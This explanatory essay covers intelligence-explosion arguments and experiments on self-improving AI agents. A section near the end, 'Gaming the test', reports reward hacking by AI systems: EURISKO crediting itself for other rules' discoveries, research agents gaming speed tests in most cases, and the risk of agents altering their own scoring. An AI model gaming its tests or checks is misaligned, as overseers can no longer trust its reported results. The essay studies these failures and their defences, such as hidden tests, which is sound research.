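Hanson's scenario depends on emulation arriving before other kinds of human-level AI. In 2016 he expected other AI to be less than halfway to human level when the first emulations appeared. Most forecasters now expect the opposite order. AI systems that learn from human work already write software and help with research, while nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away", and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly towards one. AI could shorten that wait, as it has already sped up the tracing of neurons, but AI would then have arrived before emulation.

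Hanson's economic argument requires a program that does work people will pay for and costs little to copy, wherever that program comes from. He argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that machines able to do most mental tasks as well as humans would be enough for very rapid growth. If their earnings paid for enough new hardware to double the stock at a steady rate, copying alone would produce fast exponential growth. Growth would accelerate if some of the copies worked on making the hardware cheaper or on reducing how much each copy needs.

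## Learning from human work and running many copies

AI companies train software on what people have written until it can produce similar work. Unlike emulation, this doesn't involve modelling anyone's brain.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a passage of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer runs the model on a passage, compares the prediction with the token the writer used, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely next time. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

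Predicting text well takes skill. Suppose an engineering exercise ends with the words "so the bridge can carry at most". The model may recall the number if the exercise was in its training text, but otherwise the surest way to predict it is to do the calculation. Training therefore favours parameters that carry out something like the writer's reasoning, although the steps inside the model need not resemble those in a brain.

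A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it can cover law, chemistry and programming. But it lacks the memories that an emulation of one person could have, such as those of ten years in a particular laboratory.

### What the written record leaves out

Text records the results of work better than the process of doing it. A research paper describes the experiment that succeeded but rarely mentions the ideas the team dropped, or the hunch that led them to drop one after a day instead of a month.

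In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect AI to take over chip research later than AI research, partly because chip specialists pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. These specialists also work outside the AI companies, which makes it harder for those companies to get data on how the specialists work.

AI research has less of this problem. Engineers at AI companies write code, run experiments and discuss the results on company computers, so their employers can record much of the process, including the failures. Davidson and colleagues think AI companies can generate all the data they need to automate their own work. That may be optimistic, since a record of a good researcher's decisions doesn't always contain the reasons for them. But if they are even roughly right, AIs that imitate human work will miss less in AI research than in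 other fields, and AI research is the field that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

A model trained only to predict text also learns the writers' mistakes, and its training doesn't reward it for doing better than the best writers. Companies therefore add training by trial and error, which can take a model beyond imitation.

### The cost of one more copy

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. To predict one token, a computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, it also calculates how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per token. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, while running it takes about 2N operations per token.

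After training, the company can use the same computers to run the model. If training took t seconds, the computers can do 6ND/t operations a second. A copy that handles s tokens a second needs 2N × s. Dividing the first figure by the second gives:

number of copies = 3D / (t × s)

Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The same computers could then run about 700,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts human thought at 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second. By that estimate, each copy would run slightly faster than human thought.

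A model's size alone doesn't change how many copies its training computers can run, because a model ten times larger needs ten times the computing power per token both in training and afterwards. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that developers get the most from additional computing power for training by increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. With 100 times the computing power, they would therefore use ten times as much data. If training takes the same time as before, the computers can then run ten times as many copies.

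Many copies share the same group of chips, which holds one set of parameters and uses it to continue many texts at once. Starting another copy therefore mostly means opening another session.

### Why the estimates differ

The formula counts only arithmetic, but chips also take time to move data. For each new token, a chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, along with stored data about everything the copy has read so far. One fetch of the parameters can serve many copies, but each copy has its own stored data, which grows as it works. On long tasks, most of a chip's arithmetic units can therefore sit idle while data arrives from memory. Epoch AI assumes that companies use only 5% to 30% of their chips' computing power when they run models.

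For the same reason, raw computing power is a poor guide to growth in the number of copies. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents (models that work through tasks using tools such as a web browser) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6 times.

It is even harder to say how many tokens equal an hour of human work. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of about 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which reduces the equivalent to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million,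 with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do.

Longer reasoning could shrink the number much further. Forethought considers a case in which the first AI able to do all AI research needs to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. The leading AI companies had roughly 10,000 employees in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so even millions of copies might not add much at first. Their contribution would grow as the software became more efficient.

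The largest estimates cover the whole industry. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 million to 171 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Presumably, most of these agents would work for paying customers and only some would do AI research.

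Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that computers running copies cannot be used to train the next model or test new ideas. It argues that a company should run no copies at all if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. That conclusion is too strong, because copies can also write code, check results and help choose which experiments to run. Copies may also need only a small share of a company's computing power. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027 on 6% of its computing power, though the forecast assumes large gains in efficiency first.

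### What copies can do that employees cannot

A new copy starts with everything the model learned in training, while new employees often need months to become useful. The company can shut the copy down when the job ends, or save its state and resume the work a month later. A copy that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees.

Copies can also be faster and cheaper than people. 80,000 Hours imagines a firm whose workers think sixty times as fast as a human and whose chief executive could personally oversee them all. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging cost $50–100 for a software engineer and $1–10 for GPT-5. It also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023.

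One copy can share what it learns with all the others. The simplest way is to write it down for the others to read. Developers can also train the next version of the model on records of many copies' work. Hanson doubted that anyone could merge what separate copies of a brain had learned, and language models avoid part of that difficulty. But written notes leave out whatever the copy cannot put into words, and retraining takes time.

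The main weakness of identical copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each worker gets one calculation in ten wrong. If three people do the calculation separately and take the majority answer, they will be wrong less than 3% of the time. Three copies that always misread the same problems in the same way will still be wrong 10% of the time.

Real copies differ somewhat, because models choose tokens partly at random and developers can give each copy different instructions. This variation helps with careless mistakes, but much less with gaps in the model's knowledge, and it may not add much originality. If a manager asks a thousand copies for the most promising experiment, many may suggest the same few. Economists account for such overlap with a duplication exponent, which measures how much research output grows when more researchers work at once. Phil Trammell, in a report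 summarised by Epoch AI, argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well anyone can divide, coordinate and combine their work.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI tried this on a large scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

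OpenAI started with several famous problems and divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction) in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on. When a better version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it. No research institute could retrain its staff or improve their abilities so quickly.

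The company also encouraged the groups of agents to explore different approaches, then used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

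The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 of them ran the whole time, each sent a message about every 20 minutes and produced about 40 tokens a second, five times Epoch AI's figure for human thought. At 240,000 tokens per working day, one person would need more than 2,000 years to produce 130 billion tokens. Using GPT-5's token counts on software tasks instead gives 65 to 650 years. Both conversions are very rough for mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the computing cost at several million dollars.

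The proof relied heavily on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to make a flow break down by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers, but the outside force in their construction was not smooth enough to settle the prize problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced related results twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI benefited from work the two did with its models. OpenAI denies having seen that work but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

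It is hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI was also using a new and much stronger model and reported no comparison with a smaller group on the same problem. Mathematics also suits large groups of agents unusually well, because they can do most of the work by reasoning and calculation and use Lean to check whether a finished proof is correct. Ten thousand agents looking for a better way to train AI models would also need computers for their experiments and would have to wait for the results.

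## Improving on human intelligence

Ten thousand copies of a model can do more work than one, but each copy is only as capable as the original. The argument for an intelligence explosion also depends on the copies getting better, which can mean several things.

### Faster, larger or better

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes, summarises the three forms of superhuman machine intelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others, since a very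 fast mind, for example, would have time to design a better one.

Which form helps most depends on the task. Someone who works ten times as fast can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side save much less. Groups also lose ability when they communicate poorly. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that speech is an inefficient way to combine brains. But it was a single game, and choosing a chess move is much harder to divide among many workers than writing a large piece of software.

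The benefit of thinking faster is also limited. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, AI might progress only 50 times faster, because the researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

Quality is the hardest of the three to measure. Ord points out that recent economic models instead track how efficiently AI uses computing power. These models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself.

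### Training beyond imitation

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can take a model beyond imitation. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to successful attempts more likely. This works best when a computer can check the attempt, as with a maths problem that has a known answer or a program that must pass tests.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 2% of its attempts. A thousand attempts produce about 20 correct solutions. If training on those raises the success rate to 10%, the next thousand attempts produce about 100 correct solutions. No person has to write a solution, or even be able to find one. But a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, which is one reason developers start with imitation.

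The board game Go provided an early example. The program AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, played against itself, and was far better than any human within three days.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is a recent case of AI going beyond its human examples. The agents built on methods that mathematicians had published, but nobody had written a proof for them to copy. It is unclear from the result how much of their skill came from reinforcement learning and how much from training on human writing. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because software can check a proof even if no human could have found it.

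Automatic tests can score some parts of AI research, such as code, but not others, such as the choice of a research question. AI may therefore pass human researchers at programming well before it passes them at choosing what to study.

### From AI to AI++

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's argument into premises that critics can dispute one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that no disaster, ban or lack of interest gets in the way.

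The first premise is that there will be AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers also argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He allowed centuries for this step and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

Chalmers's second premise is that AI will lead to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans. This depends on whether people can easily extend the method that produced the AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Similarly, improving the accuracy of a brain emulation only makes it a more accurate copy. Machine learning is easier to extend, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers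 have since extended the same basic method many times, which supports Chalmers on this point.

The third premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some margin. Chalmers argues that it can design a machine more intelligent than itself by at least the same margin, and so on until the sequence reaches AI++.

That step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most promising place to attack the argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries a journal published on his paper concentrated on it.

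The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique, the philosopher David Thorstad accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Returns could also diminish, for example if each gain is half the size of the last. But the thesis does not have to hold for ever. If every gain is 10%, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100.

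Chalmers expects a 10% gain in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. He argues that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who helped to design the computer, from an average person, who would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing also had an unusual education and good timing, and a single invention doesn't show what happens over many rounds of improvement.

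The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If three machines score 10, 100 and 1,000 on a test, each scores ten times as high as the last. On a logarithmic scale, they score 1, 2 and 3, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50%. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on an overall measure of intelligence. If better programmers can create still better programmers, programming ability alone can explode. Other abilities, such as scientific skill, then grow only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability.

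The second version fits current AI better. A system that proves a famous theorem but makes mistakes an ordinary person would avoid has no clear place on a scale from AI to AI++. But we can still ask whether its skill at AI research helps produce a system that is better at it.

### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks a similar question in terms of investment. If an AI puts its thinking into improving itself, how much extra thinking does it get back?

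He illustrates the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. A reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of them appeared after a delay. If they had all appeared immediately, with the same k, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth depends on both the size of the return and the wait for it, so an AI that rewrites its own code could improve much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

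Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", k is below 1 and millions of geniuses achieve little more than one would. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI grows steadily, like the world economy. In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and each round of improvement is quick. He expected an explosion, and based this largely on how human brains evolved.

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and use about a fifth of the body's energy. Larger brains would not have kept evolving unless they continued to help their owners survive and reproduce. Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. Progress also did not slow sharply, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million years, less than the step from *Australopithecus*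 to *Homo erectus*.

This is reasonable evidence that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level. It is much weaker evidence of how much a larger brain with the same wiring would help, because size and wiring changed together. Natural selection also rewards having children rather than thinking well, and a slightly cleverer person might have attracted far more mates.

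Another complication is that much of the human lead over chimpanzees may come from language, which let people build on what earlier generations had learned. A species can cross that threshold only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed it, since they cannot copy skills directly from one brain to another, and that other thresholds probably lie ahead.

The fossil record also cannot show whether a mind can improve itself, because no early human redesigned a brain. Yudkowsky instead argues that engineers should find it easier to improve a mind than evolution did. A mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, while engineers can adopt a good idea at once. But evolution could test designs on whole populations for millions of years, and engineers have to pay for every experiment.

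Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck or to improve explosively, with little room for slow, steady progress in between. AI has instead taken on a growing share of AI research over several years. He could still be right, since he was describing an AI that improves without outside help, and people still help a great deal.

### Effort and resistance

Bostrom expressed the same problem as a ratio, given in *Superintelligence 6*:

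rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does all the work itself and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls or optimisation power rises faster than intelligence.

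Bostrom expects effort to surge after "crossover", the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The notes give Google as an example of how far most technology is from that point. If Google employees spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, making the search engine 10% faster would save them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast.

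The equation is true by definition, so the case for rapid growth depends on the values that go into it. Bostrom thought resistance might be low when AI reached human level, partly because the AI could quickly read the whole internet and its owners could buy more hardware. A participant in the reading group objected that developers would probably have used these easy gains already. That objection has held up well, since companies trained their models on much of the internet and spent heavily on chips long before those models could do most human work.

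### Improving people instead

People could also try to raise their own intelligence. Bostrom expects steeply diminishing returns from better diet and public health, and perhaps a few easy gains from drugs. Genetic selection has more potential. Carl Shulman and Bostrom analysed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New Paper* (2013).

In embryo selection, doctors fertilise several eggs, read the DNA of each embryo and implant the one with the best predicted score. Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most about 9 IQ points with the methods of 2016–17. The common genetic differences these methods read explain about a third of the variation in intelligence scores, and only half of that variation occurs between siblings. The predicted scores of ten sibling embryos therefore typically differ from their average by about 6 points,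 and the best is likely to be about one and a half times as far above the average, or 9 points.

Repeating embryo selection could add more. Laboratories would turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos and select again. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* says this would fit several generations into a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up, and could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations (for IQ, one standard deviation is 15 points). The main technical obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Predictions based on ordinary people are also doubtful for embryos so far outside the normal range.

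Even if it worked, the feedback loop would be slow, because the children would need about 25 years to grow up and train before they could improve the method. OpenAI, by contrast, gave its agents a better model in the middle of the Navier–Stokes project. Chalmers suspects that enhanced brains would be at most the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because biology probably limits how fast a brain can work and the brain's architecture may limit how well it can think.

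### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of an explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few intellectual challenges. Improving only the brain would then be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else.

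Chollet also pointed out that people with very high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied, in a piece published by MIRI, that human brains are all very similar. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast, so we can learn little from his life about what such a brain could do. No one could have predicted the Moon landing from the abilities of the smartest chimpanzee, either.

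Chollet also argues from a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world contains only some of those problems and has patterns. For example, after a coin of unknown bias lands heads four times in a row, a simple statistical rule puts the chance of tails next at one in six. The rule has no advantage if the coin is fair, but it works for coins with any bias. Some methods can therefore be far more general than others without being good at everything.

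Later progress counts against part of Chollet's case, since language models solve problems in mathematics and programming without a body or a childhood. But they learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which fits Chollet's claim that much of human intelligence lies in culture. AlphaGo Zero learned without records of human games, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

Chollet has also worked on measuring the ability to adapt. In The Decoder's *francois chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. His test ARC-AGI-1 uses unfamiliar puzzles, and AI systems have since passed it. In a 2025 comment that Simon Willison quotes, Chollet accepts that passing it shows more than zero ability to adapt but calls the test very simple.

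Chollet's argument about friction has held up better. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he agrees that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He also claims that science has progressed linearly even though the resources spent on it grew exponentially. Yudkowsky answers that world output has grown exponentially. That is a good reply to the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially, but it doesn't show that they would explode, because steady exponential growth is not an explosion.

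The two partly agree about recent science. Yudkowsky accepts that progress has been roughly linear, but blames bureaucracy and the need to teach every new scientist from scratch. Copying an AI avoids much of that teaching. But if discoveries are also getting harder to find, copying knowledge will not be enough to speed up science for long.

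## Programs that modify themselves

Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky wrote about self-improving machines when there were few working examples. Several teams have since built systems that improve parts of themselves, and nearly all of these systems follow the same cycle. An AI proposes a change, the computer runs and tests the changed version, and the system keeps or discards it. The next round starts from whatever the system kept.

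A self-modifying AI system can change its model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts), the data the model trains on, or its harness. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that gives it instructions and tools and controls what it reads. Many of the best-known systems change only the harness, because training a new model costs far more than editing a program.

### From proof to testing

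The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter cycle in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code and its goal. It searches for a proof that rewriting part of itself would be useful, and makes the change only after finding one. The proof must also show that the machine would gain nothing by searching longer for a different rewrite, so the machine cannot get stuck with a change that only looks good at the time.

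Nobody can prove in advance that a change to a modern AI system will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests. Such a tool could help, but if it was designed for one set-up, it may lead the model to make mistakes in another. The effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and no one can derive it from axioms.

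Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system starts with a single coding agent, a language model in a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then tries ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.

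Every version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system picks high-scoring agents more often, but also favours those with few descendants. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on the software benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had made practical changes, such as editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The evolved harness also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not been designed around, solving 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks compared with 19% for the original harness.

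People supplied the benchmarks, the rules for choosing and keeping agents, and the model, whose weights never changed. A better harness can improve an agent's results, but the model still limits what the agent can do.

### Speeding up the training of its own model

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that indirectly affects its own underlying models. Two Gemini language models propose changes to a program, with the faster model producing many ideas and the stronger one producing fewer, better ones. Automatic evaluators run and score each new program, and the best programs go into a database that supplies examples for later proposals.

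AlphaEvolve has improved some of the programs that help to train Gemini, though it does not rewrite itself. It made a routine for multiplying large matrices 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The routine must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve would have to find many such savings to change the pace of AI development.

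AlphaEvolve has found other improvements. Its scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide, and it made FlashAttention, a routine used in many language models, up to 32.5% faster. It also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a Google AI chip. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company's engineers regularly used the system in chip design. The system had also found better rules for managing fast-access memory in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

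Those two days do not include all the human work. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first has to supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Preparing these can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

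### An agent that rewrites a research agent

The company Weco built AIDE², which applies the cycle to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. It tries one version after another until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code.

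The outer loop grades each rewritten agent on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design. While it works, the agent sees one set of scores. The grade comes from other data that it never sees:

grade = average hidden score over all tasks

A rewrite replaces the current agent only if its grade is higher. Every agent has the same budget for each task, so a rewrite cannot get a higher grade simply by having a larger budget.

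The system ran for eight days without human help and tried 99 rewrites. It accepted seven of them, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. If all the agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck, a series of 100 grades would still set about four new records after the first, on average. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Stronger evidence is that the final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of these involved improving a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used in the selection.

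The original research agent always built on its best attempt so far and reread its entire history at each step. The final version divides its effort between several strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites, and reads only a short summary of its history. On two of the benchmarks, this made the text it sent to the model about one-fiftieth as long, which left more money for further attempts.

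Not all of the new code was useful. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it changed none of the agent's choices when the team replayed it on the outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the final agent improve its performance.

Only the research agent's code could change. People chose the tasks, the budgets, the rule for accepting rewrites, the language models and the outer agent, which was Weco's human-built one throughout the main run. So AIDE² showed that one agent could repeatedly improve another, which is a weaker result than an agent improving itself.

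### Training on one's own output

Other systems change the model's weights. In STaR, one of the earliest, a language model repeatedly trains on its own written solutions that reached the correct answer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, also describes Absolute Zero, which generates its own problems and checks the answers by running code. In R-Zero, one model learns to set problems while another learns to solve them.

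In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine all three kinds of change. Their system can produce new training data from its own attempts, edit its harness, or train the model, and it chooses the order of these steps. It might first add instructions to the harness that help with a certain kind of problem, then collect the successful attempts, train the model on them, and delete the instructions because the model no longer needs them. The same model does all the work, including proposing and judging the changes, so the improvement cannot come from a stronger teacher model.

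### Gaming the test

A system that keeps whatever scores best will also keep tricks that raise the score without doing the job. This failure, called reward hacking, is the main way self-modification goes wrong. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the field, recounts an early case. In 1981 Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and revised its own rules of thumb and won a national tournament of a space-battle game. One of its rules discovered nothing but added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule succeeded, and the rule's usefulness rating soon came close to the maximum.

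Hidden tests make such tricks less effective. Suppose a research agent tries fifty programs, and one of them has memorised the answers to the examples the agent can see. That program gets the best visible score. If the agent chooses that program, it will do badly on the hidden examples and the agent will get a low grade. The outer loop will then probably discard whatever change made the agent prefer memorising.

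Srikanth and colleagues checked whether this carried over to a different kind of work. They asked agents to speed up small routines for graphics chips, then put the routines into real training programs to see whether the speed-up survived. The original agent gamed the test in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the final agent in 12 (32%), and the human-built agent in 15 (39%), so the final agent's lead over the human-built one was only three cases.

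A hidden test becomes less reliable each time a system uses it to choose between versions. After 99 rewrites, the winning version may score well partly because it fits those particular tasks, and only new tests can rule this out. The test also has to be one the system can't change. During the AIDE² run, the scoring program for one task crashed whenever a solution failed a single test case, and a rewritten agent included a patch that fixed this. The patch was legitimate, but an agent that can change how it is scored could also cheat.

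Hidden tests are also hard to build where nobody can score the answers automatically. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on targets a machine can check, such as software tests or multiple-choice answers. Almost none worked in subjects such as history or law, where experts have to judge the work. Past human decisions can sometimes provide answers to score against. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted a research paper, and were right 71% of the time. But an agent trained this way learns to agree with reviewers, not necessarily to recognise good research.

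### Better at tasks or better at improving

All the scores so far measure how well a system does its tasks. The argument for an intelligence explosion also requires each version to be better at producing the next one. Liu and colleagues stress that better task performance does not imply this. In a September survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise write that repeated optimisation is not enough to establish recursive improvement.

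An agent that gets better at writing poems, for example, has not become better at rewriting its own code. Getting better at coding is more likely to help, because changing one's own program is a coding task, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this. Its designers also tested a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that the agents that coded better were also better at making improvements. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's coding benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement.

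A direct test gives an old and a new improver the same starting agent and the same number of attempts, and compares what they produce. The *Hyperagents* team did this with agents that can rewrite both the part that does the tasks and the part that proposes changes. The team let them improve at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. For this test they froze the part that proposes changes and measured:

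improvement@50 = test score of the best of 50 new agents − test score of the starting agent

The experienced improvers achieved 0.63, while the original improver achieved 0. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine also achieved about 0, even though its designers had adapted it to the earlier tasks, so what the agents had learned did not transfer. The experienced improvers had built themselves tools, including a record of past scores and a memory for lessons. One improver noted in its memory that the most accurate paper reviewer so far was too harsh, and that it planned to combine that reviewer with a more balanced one.

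This is the clearest evidence that a system can get better at improving, but the gap exaggerates the difference in skill. The starting agents scored 0 on grading partly because they did not give their answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing that. The advantage also shrank with time. When both kinds of agent modified themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 0.64 and the inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

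Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They used the best agent from the first half of the AIDE² run to run the outer loop, and compared it with the human-built agent that had previously done so. Each improved the same research agent in three runs of 50 rewrites. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent got close to its final grade in about 20 rewrites, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but the runs varied too much for the team to call either agent better, and more runs would have been very expensive.

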